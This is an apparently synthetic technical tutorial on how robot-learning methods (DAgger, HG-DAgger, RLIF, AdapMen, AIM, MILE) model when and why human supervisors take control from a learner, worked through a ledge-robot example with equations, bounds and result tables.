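# Models of when and why human supervisors take over from a machine

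## What a takeover is and what a learning algorithm records

In many automated systems, a person watches the machine and can take control of it. For example, a safety driver sits behind the wheel of a self-driving car, and a warehouse operator watches several robot arms on a screen. This person is the *supervisor*, and the machine being trained is the *learner*. A *takeover* is the moment when the supervisor takes control from the learner. An *intervention* is the period of human control that follows, until the supervisor hands control back.

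Interventions are attractive as training data because people already produce them while keeping a machine out of trouble. Each one usually shows what to do in a difficult situation. Its timing is also a clue to what the learner had been doing wrong, but one that is hard to interpret because supervisors rarely explain why they stepped in when they did. A *takeover model* replaces the missing explanation with an assumed rule that gives the probability of a takeover based on what the supervisor sees, believes and wants.

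### States, actions and values

We will use one small example throughout. A robot stands at a fork and has to reach a goal. The short route runs beside a ledge. On this route the robot loses 10 points for time, and with probability *p* it falls and loses another 100. The long route stays away from the ledge, and the robot loses 16 points by taking it. A person with a hand controller watches and can take over at any step.

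The *state*, *s*, describes the situation at one moment, such as the robot's position and speed. An *action*, *a*, is what the robot does next. A *policy*, π, is a rule that gives an action for every state, or a probability for each possible action. The *reward*, *r*, is a number that scores a single step. Penalties are negative rewards, so a fall might score −100. A *discount factor*, γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. With γ = 0.9, a reward three steps away is multiplied by 0.9³, or about 0.73.

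Two further quantities add up rewards over time. The *value function* V is the total discounted reward to expect from a state onward:

V^π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], starting in s and following π.

E stands for the average over chance events. The function Q^π(s, a) is the same sum with the first action fixed at *a* and later actions chosen by the policy π. These are the textbook definitions, and *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) builds a method for learning from takeovers on them. Without discounting, Q at the fork is −16 for the long route and −(10 + 100p) for the short one.

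In the usual set-up, the learner has no access to the reward. The supervisor has at least a rough sense of it, which is why the supervisor's behaviour is worth studying.

### Why demonstrations alone fall short

The simplest way to train a policy from a person, called *behavioural cloning*, is to record the person doing the task and fit a policy that reproduces their action in each recorded state. Its weakness is that the recordings cover only the states an expert reaches, and a learner that makes mistakes soon reaches states that aren't in the recordings.

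Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe how errors can compound when a policy learns from an expert's demonstrations. If the policy errs with probability ε per step in the states the expert visits, the expected number of mistakes over T steps can be of order T²ε, because one mistake puts the machine in a state the demonstrations never covered, where it is more likely to make another. With one error per thousand steps and a run of 100 steps, linear growth would give 0.1 expected mistakes, while the quadratic bound is 10.

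They saw the effect in two video games. In a kart race on a track floating in space, a policy trained on a human expert's laps kept falling off. Training on more laps did not help, because the laps were nearly all alike and included no examples of how to recover. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that jumped well before reaching each obstacle. The policy trained on its play often got stuck right up against an obstacle, where the planner had never been. The ledge robot has the same problem if its teacher always walks it down the middle of the path, because the data include no examples of stepping back from the edge.

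Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It first fits a policy to ordinary demonstrations. The learner then runs its own policy, and the expert labels every state it visited with the action they would have chosen. The algorithm adds these labels to all the earlier data, refits the policy and repeats. In the kart race, each round added one lap, about 1,000 data points, and after 15 rounds the policy no longer fell off the track.

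The theoretical gain is that the extra cost relative to the expert grows as uTε, where *u* is the most a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. If the expert can recover within a few steps, *u* is small. If the mistake can't be repaired, as may well be the case with a fall from a ledge, *u* can be on the order of T, and the guarantee is no better than the one for cloning.

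### From labelling to taking over

DAgger is awkward for human experts. In its simplest form, the learner drives while the person supplies steering labels that have no effect on the car, so the person lacks the feedback people rely on to steer. Versions that switch control between the two at random give the person some influence, but the controls then seem to lag. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, compare this to the oscillations pilots can cause by over-correcting an aircraft, and propose giving the expert uninterrupted stretches of control instead.

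In HG-DAgger ("HG" for human-gated) the learner drives until the expert judges that it has entered an unsafe region. The expert then takes over, brings the vehicle back to safety and returns control. Formally there is a *permitted set* P of states that the expert considers safe, and a gate g(x) that equals 1 when the state x lies outside P and 0 otherwise. The combined system follows

π(x) = g(x)·π_H(x) + (1 − g(x))·π_N(o),

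where π_H is the human's policy, π_N is the learner's (the "novice") and *o* is what the learner's sensors report of x. Only the actions taken while g = 1 go into the training set. The set P exists in the expert's head, and the algorithm never receives a description of it.

The test task was to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane, one-way road, with an obstacle roughly every 30 metres. All methods started from a policy cloned on 10,000 expert actions and then added about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or cloning, as measured by collisions and road departures per metre. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the learner was in control more of the time. Kelly and colleagues suspect that perceived lag had begun to spoil the expert's labels. HG-DAgger collected fewer than 2,000 actions in its last round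 because the learner by then avoided the unsafe regions without help.

HG-DAgger models the supervisor as a rule for when to take over and a policy for what to do afterwards. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) write the rule as a gating function g and the policy as π_h, and let both depend on the last several steps as well as the current state. Separating the two is useful because a person can be good at one and poor at the other. Luo and colleagues argue that detecting a mistake is often easier than correcting it well, and some of their simulated supervisors act on a weak policy but judge the learner by a better one.

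In a pilot study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, eight people supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks, and their corrections scored worse than both a trained reference policy and ordinary human demonstrations. The scores came from a learned value function, so they are an indirect measure, but they are still evidence against treating every correction as expert advice.

### What the log contains

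*MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) defines the record at every time step as the state s, the robot's action a_r, the human's action a_h and the next state s′. Because a_h is undefined whenever the person does not step in, the record also gives a yes-or-no flag for human control. An invented log for the ledge robot might look like this.

| Step | State | Learner's action | Human action | Human in control? |
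|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At the fork | Turn onto short route | – | 0 |
| 2 | Short route, 1.0 m from edge | Walk ahead | – | 0 |
| 3 | Short route, 0.5 m from edge | Walk ahead | Step away from edge | 1 |
| 4 | Short route, 1.0 m from edge | Walk ahead | Walk ahead | 1 |
| 5 | Short route, 1.0 m from edge | Walk ahead | – | 0 |

The takeover happens at step 3, where the flag changes from 0 to 1, and the intervention covers steps 3 and 4. HG-DAgger would train on those two rows and ignore the rest. With an emergency stop, there is no human action to record, only when someone pressed the button.

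No row records the supervisor's reason, and the rows often omit part of what the supervisor saw. The person may have noticed loose gravel that the robot's sensors do not pick up, which is why Kelly and colleagues distinguish the full state x from the learner's observation *o*. The column for the learner's action can also be misleading. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that the person has to decide before seeing the robot's action at that step, since few robots can announce each movement and wait for approval. If so, the supervisor at step 3 responded to a guess about what the robot would do, and the log does not record that guess.

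### Who decides when control changes hands

HG-DAgger is *human-gated*, meaning that the person chooses when to take over, which requires their constant attention. In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) point out that this becomes impractical when a few people must oversee many robots, and develop a *robot-gated* alternative, in which the machine's software requests help.

The system requests human help when a state is novel or risky. A state is novel if several copies of the policy, trained on different samples of the data, output conflicting actions. It is risky if the estimated chance of completing the task from there is low. The operator sets the share of time steps at which requests may occur, and the software derives its thresholds from that number. Ten people used the system to run three simulated robots while doing a separate concentration task. The robots' performance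 was 80% higher than with the next best algorithm, and the people's performance was 58% higher.

*Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) criticises robot gating on the grounds that people are sensitive to delay, and that demands for a few actions at unpredictable moments tire them and can destabilise the machine. ThriftyDAgger partly addresses this by using a stricter test for returning control than for requesting it, which makes interventions longer and switches rarer. *Reward-DAgger* (2026) still uses robot gating, basing its requests on a general-purpose model's estimates of task progress, with settings that stay fixed throughout training. *BlenDAgger* (2026) removes the gate and mixes the person's corrections with the learner's actions.

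The two kinds of gate differ in what can be learned from their timing. In a robot-gated system, engineers wrote the rule for requesting help, so the moment of a request is no evidence of what the person wants. In a human-gated system, the person decides when to step in, using a rule that nobody has written down. A system can also combine the two. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) describes the human's criterion as a function of the state, the robot's action and the human's preferred action, whereas the robot's criterion cannot use the human's preferred action. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for judging robot behaviour, reports that this system learns a stand-in for the human's rule and uses it to decide when to request help. The timing of its requests therefore depends on how well it has learned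 when a person would have stepped in.

### Copying the correction and reading the timing

A learning algorithm can use an intervention in two ways. It can copy the correction, adjusting the policy to produce the person's action in the states where the person was in control. Or it can learn from when the person takes over, treating a takeover as a sign that the person disapproved of what the learner had just done, and the absence of one as a sign that its behaviour was acceptable.

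An algorithm can learn both from the fact that a person took over and from what the person did next. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) is based on the observation that people tend to step in when a robot struggles to enter a tight part of a task and return control once it is through. Their interventions therefore show where the difficulty lies and how to get past it. Spencer and colleagues label most of the learner's run before a takeover as good enough and the final part as bad, and they also train the learner to imitate the correction. In their driving experiments, the learner learned to avoid collisions from about one minute of expert control.

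The two uses can lead a learner to behave differently. Luo and colleagues imagine a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A learner that copies the correction learns to brake hard. Their algorithm instead gives a reward of −1 to the step before a takeover and 0 to every other step, which trains the learner to avoid the situations that made someone brake.

An algorithm can copy a supervisor's corrections without a model of takeovers. The pair at step 3 consists of a state and the action a person took there, and it is equally usable whether the person stepped in from fear, impatience or habit, as long as the correction is a good one. The supervisor's timing does determine which states enter the data, since a nervous supervisor corrects the machine in the middle of the path and a slow one corrects it near the edge. But the algorithm can fit the policy without modeling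 how the supervisor decides when to step in.

Reading the timing is an inference from an effect back to its cause, and it cannot start without some account of how the cause produces the effect. Let *w* stand for what the supervisor wants, for instance how many points they would charge for a fall. By Bayes' rule,

P(w | takeover) ∝ P(takeover | s, a, w) · P(w).

The last term is the prior belief, and the term before it is a takeover model. For a step without a takeover, 1 − P(takeover | s, a, w) replaces that term. Algorithms that don't use this formula explicitly still rely on some assumption about when supervisors take over. The −1 label makes sense only if, as Luo and colleagues state, the decision of when to intervene correlates with how poorly the learner is acting. Even a well-timed takeover is only partial evidence. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) note in *The Geometry of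 Learning to Avoid Interventions* that it shows that a behaviour should stop, but not what should replace it.

Suppose the supervisor grabs the controller just as the robot turns onto the short route. They may think *p* is high on this particular ledge, or they may accept the designers' figure for *p* but count a fall as far worse than 100 points. They may have expected the robot to walk closer to the edge than it was going to. Or they may have lost patience after the robot spent a minute at the fork without choosing a route. The row in the log could be the same in all four cases, but the right lesson ranges from "avoid all ledges" to "decide faster". A common starting assumption in robot learning is that the supervisor compares the value of their own action with that of the learner's, and steps in when theirs is better by some fixed margin.

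## Taking over when the human's action looks better by a fixed margin

Luo and colleagues turned this assumption into a formula so that a program could stand in for the supervisor in their experiments. At each step the program takes over with probability

P(takeover | s) = β, if Q_ref(s, π_exp(s)) > Q_ref(s, π(s)) + δ,

P(takeover | s) = 1 − β, otherwise.

The learner is about to take the action π(s), and the supervisor would take π_exp(s) instead. Q_ref is the supervisor's estimate of the reward each action would lead to. The difference between the two estimates is the *value gap*, and δ is the *threshold* it has to exceed for the supervisor to take over. β is the probability that the supervisor follows this rule, taking over when the gap exceeds δ and not otherwise. Luo and colleagues choose a value close to 1, such as 0.95.

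The larger δ is, the more serious a fault must be before the supervisor steps in. Once the gap exceeds δ, the supervisor takes over with probability β, however large the gap is.

### Judging by a better policy than one's own

The rule involves two policies besides the learner's. The supervisor's policy, π_exp, is how they act after taking over. The reference policy, π_ref, is the standard they use to judge actions, even if they can't carry it out themselves. Q_ref is the Q function of π_ref. The two policies are separate because spotting a mistake is often easier than correcting it. In the ledge example, the supervisor may see that the robot is too close to the edge but still oversteer after grabbing the controller.

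This separation has some odd effects. Q_ref scores an action as if good play will follow it, but a takeover may last for many steps, so a clumsy supervisor who decides by Q_ref will overrate their own takeover. The rule also predicts that supervisors leave a bad action alone when their own would be no better. Suppose the robot's next action is 20 points worse than the best one by the reference values, and the supervisor's would be 25 points worse. The gap is −5, so the supervisor will probably not step in. An algorithm that treats the lack of a takeover as approval would then count the robot's action as acceptable.

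### Takeovers without a cause

With β = 0.95, the supervisor also steps in on 5% of the steps where they have no reason to. If each step is an independent chance to step in, a faultless run of 200 steps has 10 spurious takeovers on average, and the chance of having none is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,500. Luo and colleagues chose the value 0.95 for their model and did not measure it on anyone.

At this error rate, spurious takeovers can outnumber justified ones once the learner has become good. If one step in 100 has a gap above δ, then 100 steps produce on average 0.95 justified takeovers and 99 × 0.05 = 4.95 spurious ones, so only about 16% of takeovers are justified. Repeated visits to the same state provide stronger evidence if the supervisor's slips are independent. If the supervisor takes over on two visits out of two, the probability that the learner's action there is at fault rises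 to about 78%, and after three out of three it is about 99%. An algorithm that relies on this model may therefore need the learner to repeat a mistake several times before it can identify the mistake reliably.

### The takeover boundary at the ledge

At the fork, the long route is worth −16 and the short one −(10 + 100p), where *p* is the chance of a fall. If the supervisor would take the long route and the learner turns onto the short one, the value gap is

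−16 + (10 + 100p) = 100p − 6.

The long route is better when 100p − 6 is positive, so when p is above 0.06. With a threshold of δ = 2, the supervisor has reason to take over only when 100p − 6 > 2, so when p is above 0.08.

| Chance of a fall, p | Value of the short route | Value gap | Probability of a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −15 | −1 | 0.05 |
| 0.06 | −16 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.07 | −17 | 1 | 0.05 |
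| 0.09 | −19 | 3 | 0.95 |
| 0.20 | −30 | 14 | 0.95 |

This supervisor is neutral about risk: a 7% chance of losing 100 points weighs exactly as much as a certain loss of 7.

When *p* is between 0.06 and 0.08, the supervisor thinks that the learner has chosen the worse route but lets it carry on. A learner that tries only to avoid takeovers has no reason to change its route in this range. It loses at most 2 points per run on average by staying on the worse route, but the robot may keep using a path where it falls 8 times in 100. The width of the range depends on the penalty for a fall. At 1,000 points per fall, the long route becomes better at *p* = 0.006 and the takeovers start at 0.008.

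The threshold also makes it harder to infer what the supervisor wants. Suppose an algorithm knows *p* for each ledge but does not know *c*, the points this supervisor would deduct for a fall. The gap is cp − 6, and takeovers begin where cp = 6 + δ. If takeovers in the log begin at p = 0.08, the supervisor may deduct 100 points and have a threshold of 2, or deduct 75 and have no threshold. Ledges with a longer detour would distinguish the two cases. If the long route's deduction were 26 points instead of 16, takeovers would begin at p = 0.18 for the supervisor who deducts 100 for a fall and at about 0.21 for the one who deducts 75.

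Luo and colleagues analyse the fixed margin in their theory, but they report that a relative one was effective in practice. In the relative version, the supervisor takes over with probability β if

0.97 × Q_ref(s, π_exp(s)) > Q_ref(s, π(s)).

When values are positive, the relative rule sets a margin of 3% of the value of the supervisor's own action. Negative values reverse the margin. At the ledge, 0.97 × (−16) is −15.52, so the supervisor would take over at p = 0.055 and above, even in cases where the learner's route is slightly better than theirs. Adding a bonus of 100 points to both routes would move the boundary to about 0.085, although it doesn't change the difference between them. The fixed margin keeps the boundary at 0.08 with or without the bonus. Anyone using the relative rule for a task scored in penalties should first check whether the values are negative.

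### How much a takeover-avoiding learner can lose

RLIF's rewards of −1 train the learner to make takeovers rare. Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best possible one:

V* − V_learner ≤ min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp) + δε/(1 − γ).

Measured from the start of a run, V* is the value of the best possible policy, V_ref is the value of the reference policy, and V_exp is the value of the supervisor's own policy. ε is the share of states visited by the learner in which its action differs from the supervisor's, or the share in which it differs from the reference policy's, whichever is larger.

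In the proof, β is above 0.5, so actions with a gap above δ lead to takeovers more often than other actions, and a perfectly trained learner stops choosing them. Every action it still chooses is at most δ worse than its teacher's, and it can be worse only in the share ε of states where the two differ. The average loss per step is therefore at most δε. With discounting, an endless run counts as 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ) steps, which gives the last term of the bound. The teacher's own shortfall is added to this. Because the learner stays close to both teachers, the smaller of their two shortfalls applies.

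Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and γ = 0.99, so no policy can earn more than 100. The best policy earns 90, the reference policy 85 and the supervisor's own policy 40, with δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1. The learner then falls short of the best policy by at most min(5, 50) + 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 = 10, so it earns at least 80, twice what the supervisor's policy earns.

For DAgger, Luo and colleagues derive the bound V* − V_exp + δε/(1 − γ), which guarantees only 35 points in the example. They conclude that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger. This claim is weaker than it sounds because it compares the most each method could lose, not their actual losses. DAgger's ε also counts only disagreements with the supervisor, so it can be smaller than RLIF's. Instead of copying labels, the "DAgger" learner in the proof avoids takeovers by a supervisor who judges by their own policy, which makes it a special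 case of RLIF.

A more serious problem is that the proof assumes a stricter supervisor than the formula does. The supervisor in the proof steps in if the learner's action is more than δ worse than the reference policy's action or more than δ worse than their own. The formula includes only the comparison with their own action. Under the formula, a learner that copied the clumsy supervisor exactly would have a gap of zero everywhere, so the supervisor would take over only at random. The learner would earn 40 points in the example, not the guaranteed 80.

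The proof also assumes that the supervisor's own policy would pass both tests, so each of the supervisor's actions must be within δ of the reference policy's. A supervisor who earns 45 points less than the reference policy over 100 effective steps can meet that condition only if δ is at least 0.45. The guarantee therefore covers poor supervisors only if they are also tolerant, which raises the last term of the bound. Luo and colleagues use a problem with one state and two actions to argue that the loss can be as large as the bound allows. A sign error in their algebra places the learner δ above the better teacher instead of δ below, but the example works once the sign is corrected.

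They also tested the method on a 6 × 6 grid, where exact computation was possible, with a narrow best route from one corner to the other. The learner found the best policy along that route from takeovers alone. Its learned values differed from the true ones, as one would expect, since the only information it received was when someone would have stopped it.

### Weak supervisors with good judgement

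The main simulations used a two-legged walker, a one-legged hopper, and a robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom that has to rotate a pen. Luo and colleagues trained simulated supervisors of different quality and let each take over either by the value rule or at random moments. The pen scores are success rates. The walker and hopper scores are percentages of a standard expert's score, so they can exceed 100. The last column gives HG-DAgger's scores for comparison.

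| Task | Supervisor's own level | RLIF, value-based takeovers | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Pen | 40 | 81 | 34 | 60 |
| Pen | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walker | 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Walker | 70 | 100 | 76 | 45 |
| Walker | 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopper | 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 |
| Hopper | 40 | 108 | 104 | 41 |
| Hopper | 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

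The timing of takeovers mattered most on the walker with the weakest supervisor, where the value rule led to a score of 103 and random takeovers led to 19. With the strongest supervisor on the same task, random takeovers did almost as well as value-based ones. The general direction is clear enough, but the exact differences deserve little weight because some of the results for random takeovers varied a great deal between runs (one score of 76 has a spread of ±50).

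A supervisor who scores 15 could produce a learner that scores 108 partly because the learner began with expert data. It had 50 recorded runs on the pen and hopper tasks and 10 on the walker. Behavioural cloning alone scored 65 on the hopper, 54 on the pen and 44 on the walker. The supervisor, though clumsy, also judged actions by very good estimates of their value.

Luo and colleagues tested the effect of those values by making them worse. In the main walker results, Q_ref came from the data of a policy at the 110% level. When it came from a policy at the 10% level instead, the learner's score fell from 109 to 79 with the strongest supervisor and from 103 to 34 with the weakest. It fell from 100 to 39 with the middle supervisor, though the paper gives that supervisor's level as 70% in one place and 40% in another. Values from a 60% policy gave scores of 86 with the strongest supervisor and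 67 with the weakest. When the supervisor is poor at the task, the learner's score depends much more on how well the supervisor can tell good actions from bad ones.

The advantage over HG-DAgger is harder to interpret because the comparison changes both the takeover rule and the learning method. In these simulations, the HG-DAgger supervisor took over when the learner's action was too far from their own, not when its value was too low. The learning algorithm also matters. With implicit Q-learning, a method designed for fixed data sets, value-based takeovers led to an average of 43 on the pen, compared with 36 for random takeovers. On the walker, the averages were 38 for value-based takeovers and 50 for random ones, and on the hopper both were 27.

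*Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (2023) provides separate evidence that the takeover rule affects whether a weak teacher limits the learner. Its system, TS2C, trained simulated drivers under teachers of high, medium and low quality. Under two earlier systems with different takeover rules, students of the medium and low teachers could not perform much better than their teachers. Under TS2C they did, and training was also safer.

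None of these supervisors was a person. Luo and colleagues concede that their rule may not fully represent human behaviour, and Teegavarapu and colleagues report that common models of takeovers do not match what people do (discussed in a later section).

### A threshold based on how well the learner copies

In RLIF, someone has to choose δ. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *How to Guide Your Learner*, instead derive a threshold from the purpose of a takeover, which for them is teaching. Their system, AdapMen, is robot-gated, because software compares the expert's action with the learner's at every step and decides who gets control. But the derivation also gives a reason why a sensible human teacher would have a threshold at all.

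A correction has a price even if the expert is perfect, because the learner will not copy it perfectly. Let ε_b be the rate at which the learner fails to reproduce what it was taught, and Δ the most that one failure can cost. Leaving the learner in control costs the value gap. Giving control to the expert costs up to Δε_b, because that is what imperfect copying can lose. The expert should therefore take over when

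Q_exp(s, expert's action) − Q_exp(s, learner's action) ≥ Δε_b,

where Q_exp is the value function of the expert's policy. If a failure can cost 100 points and the learner copies 98% of corrections, the threshold is 2 points, the same as the δ of the supervisor at the ledge. Correcting smaller mistakes isn't worth it, because the learner would probably lose as much by copying badly.

In practice nobody knows Δ, so Liu and colleagues work out what happens under any threshold. Call it θ, and let *f* be the share of steps on which the gap exceeds it. (They write *p* and δ, which have other meanings here.) For a run of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the learner falls short of the expert by at most

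θH + f·ε_b·H².

The term θH is the loss from mistakes that the expert lets pass. The other term is the loss from copying errors, which can compound over a run. Raising θ increases θH but lowers *f*. At θ = 0 the expert controls every step and *f* is 1, which leaves ε_bH², the bound for behavioural cloning.

Liu and colleagues choose the threshold that makes the two terms equal, θ = *f*·ε_b·H. Suppose a run has 100 steps, the learner miscopies 1% of the time and the expert takes over on 20% of steps. Then θ is 0.2, and the learner loses at most 20 + 20 = 40 points, whereas cloning could lose all 100. Once the expert takes over on only 5% of steps, θ falls to 0.05 and the bound to 10. The software recalculates θ during training from the latest values of *f* and ε_b, so a person sets only the starting value.

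The bound improves further if large gaps are rare. When the share of steps with a gap above a given size falls exponentially with that size, the loss grows in proportion to H rather than H², apart from logarithmic factors. Liu and colleagues tested this condition in the driving simulator MetaDrive and six Atari games, and it held in nearly all of them. AdapMen achieved the highest return and success rate in MetaDrive and the best results in five of the six games. In MetaDrive the threshold and the share of takeovers both fell during training.

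An expert who follows this rule becomes stricter as the learner improves. If human supervisors behave similarly, an algorithm that assumes a constant δ will overestimate the mistakes behind late takeovers. It will treat them as being as large as the mistakes that prompted early takeovers, even though the supervisor has started taking over for smaller ones.

Liu and colleagues provide a little evidence on whether people time their takeovers to suit the learner. They replaced the trained expert in MetaDrive with a human driver, and every method got worse. Cloning lost 75% of its performance. HG-DAgger, in which the driver chose when to take over, did only slightly better than cloning and used more expert actions than AdapMen, which had the best final result. They conclude that human teaching strategies are unreliable and that an objective criterion is needed. The experiment appears to have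 used only one driver, which is weak support for such a general conclusion, but the result does fit the view that people take over to keep the car on the road and not to produce good training data.

### Distance between actions

A value-based rule needs the supervisor's value function, which an algorithm rarely has outside simulations, but the algorithm usually has actions to compare. Liu and colleagues show that the value gap at step *h* cannot exceed D × (H − h), where D is the total variation distance between the expert's and the learner's action probabilities. D is 0 if the two policies have the same action probabilities and 1 if they never choose the same action. Because each step gives at most one point of reward, a different choice can lose at most one point for each step left. A version of AdapMen that used this kind of divergence instead of values did about as well in MetaDrive.

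The inequality guarantees a small gap when the choices are nearly identical, but it doesn't guarantee a large gap when they differ. Suppose the robot first has to cross an open square with a pillar in the middle. Steering runs from −1 (hard left) to +1 (hard right).

| Situation | Supervisor's steering | Learner's steering | Squared difference | Value gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pillar on the open square | −0.6 | +0.6 | 1.44 | 0.3 |
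| Short route, close to the edge | 0.0 | +0.1 | 0.01 | 10 |

The supervisor would pass the pillar on the left, but the robot passes it on the right, which takes slightly longer and lowers the value by 0.3 points. Near the edge, the robot steers a little further towards the drop than the supervisor would, which raises its chance of falling by 0.1 and lowers the value by 10 points. A supervisor with a value threshold of 2 takes over at the edge but not at the pillar. A supervisor who compares steering, with a threshold of 0.25 on the squared difference, takes over at the pillar but not at the edge. An algorithm that models this second supervisor as comparing values will learn that passing a pillar on the right is a serious mistake and that drifting towards a drop is fine.

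The distance between the two actions is a fair substitute for the gap in value in tasks where mistakes of the same size reduce value by about the same amount everywhere. If value falls off smoothly on both sides of the supervisor's action, the gap is roughly ½kd², where *d* is the distance and *k* measures how steeply the value falls. A fixed limit on distance therefore matches a fixed limit on value only if *k* is the same in every state. For example, the two limits don't match in a task where *k* is large beside a ledge and close to zero on open ground.

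### A learned score with a moving threshold

*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* presents AIM, a system that requests help based on a score it learns from the expert's corrections. In each state where the expert has acted, training pushes the score of the expert's action towards −1, and pushes the score of the learner's action towards +1 if the squared distance between the two actions exceeds its average in the data. Another training term passes scores back to earlier steps, so that AIM can request help before a disagreement occurs. In MetaDrive, removing that term cut the success rate from 82% to 57%.

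The learner requests help when its score is above a moving threshold, set at the 95th percentile of its current scores in the states it has visited on its own. The top 5% of those states are always above the threshold, so requests can become rarer only if the learner stops reaching states that score that high. This seems to happen on a simple test road, where the learner requested help only near traffic cones and a roadblock after 2,000 steps, and not at all after 4,000.

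With a budget of 2,000 steps of expert attention, AIM reached a success rate of 82% in MetaDrive, close to the expert's own 84%. ThriftyDAgger, by Hoque and colleagues, reached 58%, and HG-DAgger reached 61%. The budget works against HG-DAgger because it counts every step the expert has to watch, and HG-DAgger's expert supplied about 900 corrections, compared with about 1,900 from AIM's. The comparison with ThriftyDAgger is more even, since it used 2,000 corrections. In a grid world with several rooms, AIM reached 63% with about 400 expert steps, while ThriftyDAgger reached 42% with 2,000.

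AIM's stated aim is to recover the human's takeover rule, but its score mostly measures the distance between actions. When a takeover happens affects which states enter the data, but the labels of −1 and +1 depend only on whether the two actions differ. The experts in the experiments were trained networks that took over whenever the distance was too large, so the results cannot show whether AIM would learn a rule based on values. In the grid world, any difference counts as a disagreement, so a learner that turns around with two left turns disagrees with an expert who makes two right turns, even though the learner's choice is no worse.

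### Doubt at the moment of takeover

In HG-DAgger, Kelly and colleagues use takeovers to calibrate a warning signal that requires no comparison with the supervisor's action. The learner is an *ensemble*, a group of neural networks trained for the same task, and its *doubt* in a state measures how much the networks' outputs vary there. Each time the human takes over, the algorithm logs the learner's doubt. The threshold τ is the average of the last quarter of the log, because those entries come from policies most like the final one. Any state with doubt of at most τ belongs to the estimated safe set.

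In simulation, the trained learner drove much better from starting points inside this set than from similar ones outside it. It had about 0.6 collisions per kilometre when it started inside the set and 7.5 when it started outside. It left the road 0.6 times per kilometre from inside and 12.1 times from outside. Across 40 random obstacle layouts, τ was close to the best possible threshold for separating free space from obstacles and off-road areas. The driver's takeovers therefore marked a useful boundary, even though the driver never saw the ensemble's doubt values.

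τ is less convincing as a model of when the driver takes over. It is an average, so if the doubt values at takeover are spread evenly around it, half of those takeovers happened in states the algorithm now classifies as safe. Doubt is also high where the networks disagree about something harmless, such as which side of a pillar to pass, and low where they all make the same dangerous mistake.

The AIM paper illustrates both kinds of failure with two MetaDrive runs. In one, the car in front turned sharply and the expert stepped in, but the networks' disagreement had given no warning. In the other, the networks disagreed enough to trigger a request on a bend that the expert trusted the learner to take.

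Doubt depends only on the state, but the value gap, the distance between actions and AIM's score all require the learner's next action. The software can read that action before the machine moves, while a person with a hand on the controller usually has to guess it.

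## How the supervisor's forecast and the cost of stepping in enter the decision

Supervisors usually have to guess the learner's next action. They compare this forecast with what they would do themselves, then decide whether the difference is worth the effort of stepping in. Korkmaz and Bıyık give the example of a household robot moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a counter. Someone watching will probably step in because they expect the robot to break the jar. If the jar is plastic, they may expect the same collision and let it happen. Korkmaz and Bıyık's learning method, MILE, combines the forecast, the stakes and the effort in one formula for the probability of a takeover.

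### From a forecast to a probability

The forecast is itself a policy, written π̂. It is the supervisor's *mental model* of the learner: the probability they give to each action the learner might take next. To the supervisor, leaving the learner in control is worth the average value of those actions. If the supervisor would take action *a* themselves, they take over with probability

P(takeover | s, a) = Φ(Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c),

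where a′ is an action drawn from π̂ and *c* is the *takeover cost*, the effort of stepping in. Φ(x) is the probability that a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. One way to interpret the formula is that the supervisor misjudges the value gap by a random amount and takes over when the judged gap exceeds *c*. Statisticians call this a probit model.

If the chance of a fall on the short route is 0.08, the short route is worth −18 and the long one −16. A supervisor who would take the long route, but thinks the robot is equally likely to choose either, values leaving it alone at −17, which is 1.0 less than the value of the long route.

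| Supervisor's forecast | Value of leaving the robot alone | Value gap | Takeover probability, c = 0.5 | Takeover probability, c = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of the short route | −18 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Either route equally likely | −17 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Certain of the long route | −16 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

The calculation does not include the robot's actual choice, so in the middle row the supervisor is as likely to interrupt a robot that was about to take the long route as one about to take the short route. An algorithm that treats the takeover as criticism of the robot's chosen action will sometimes penalise the right choice.

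The cost *c* has the same role as the threshold δ in RLIF, but the probability of a takeover changes gradually around it. In RLIF the probability jumps from 0.05 to 0.95 at δ, while in MILE it is 0.5 when the gap equals *c* and rises from 0.05 to 0.95 as the gap widens by about 3.3 points. A large mistake is therefore more likely to cause a takeover than a small one, as it should be in the jar example.

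The supervisor's own choice is also somewhat random. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that people choose better actions more often, without always choosing the best:

π_h(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all available actions. Researchers call this a *Boltzmann* or noisily rational policy. At the fork, the two routes differ by 2 points, so the supervisor would choose the long one e² ≈ 7.4 times as often as the short one, or 88% of the time. The overall takeover probability is the average over what the supervisor might do:

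P(takeover | s) = Σ π_h(a | s) · Φ(Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c).

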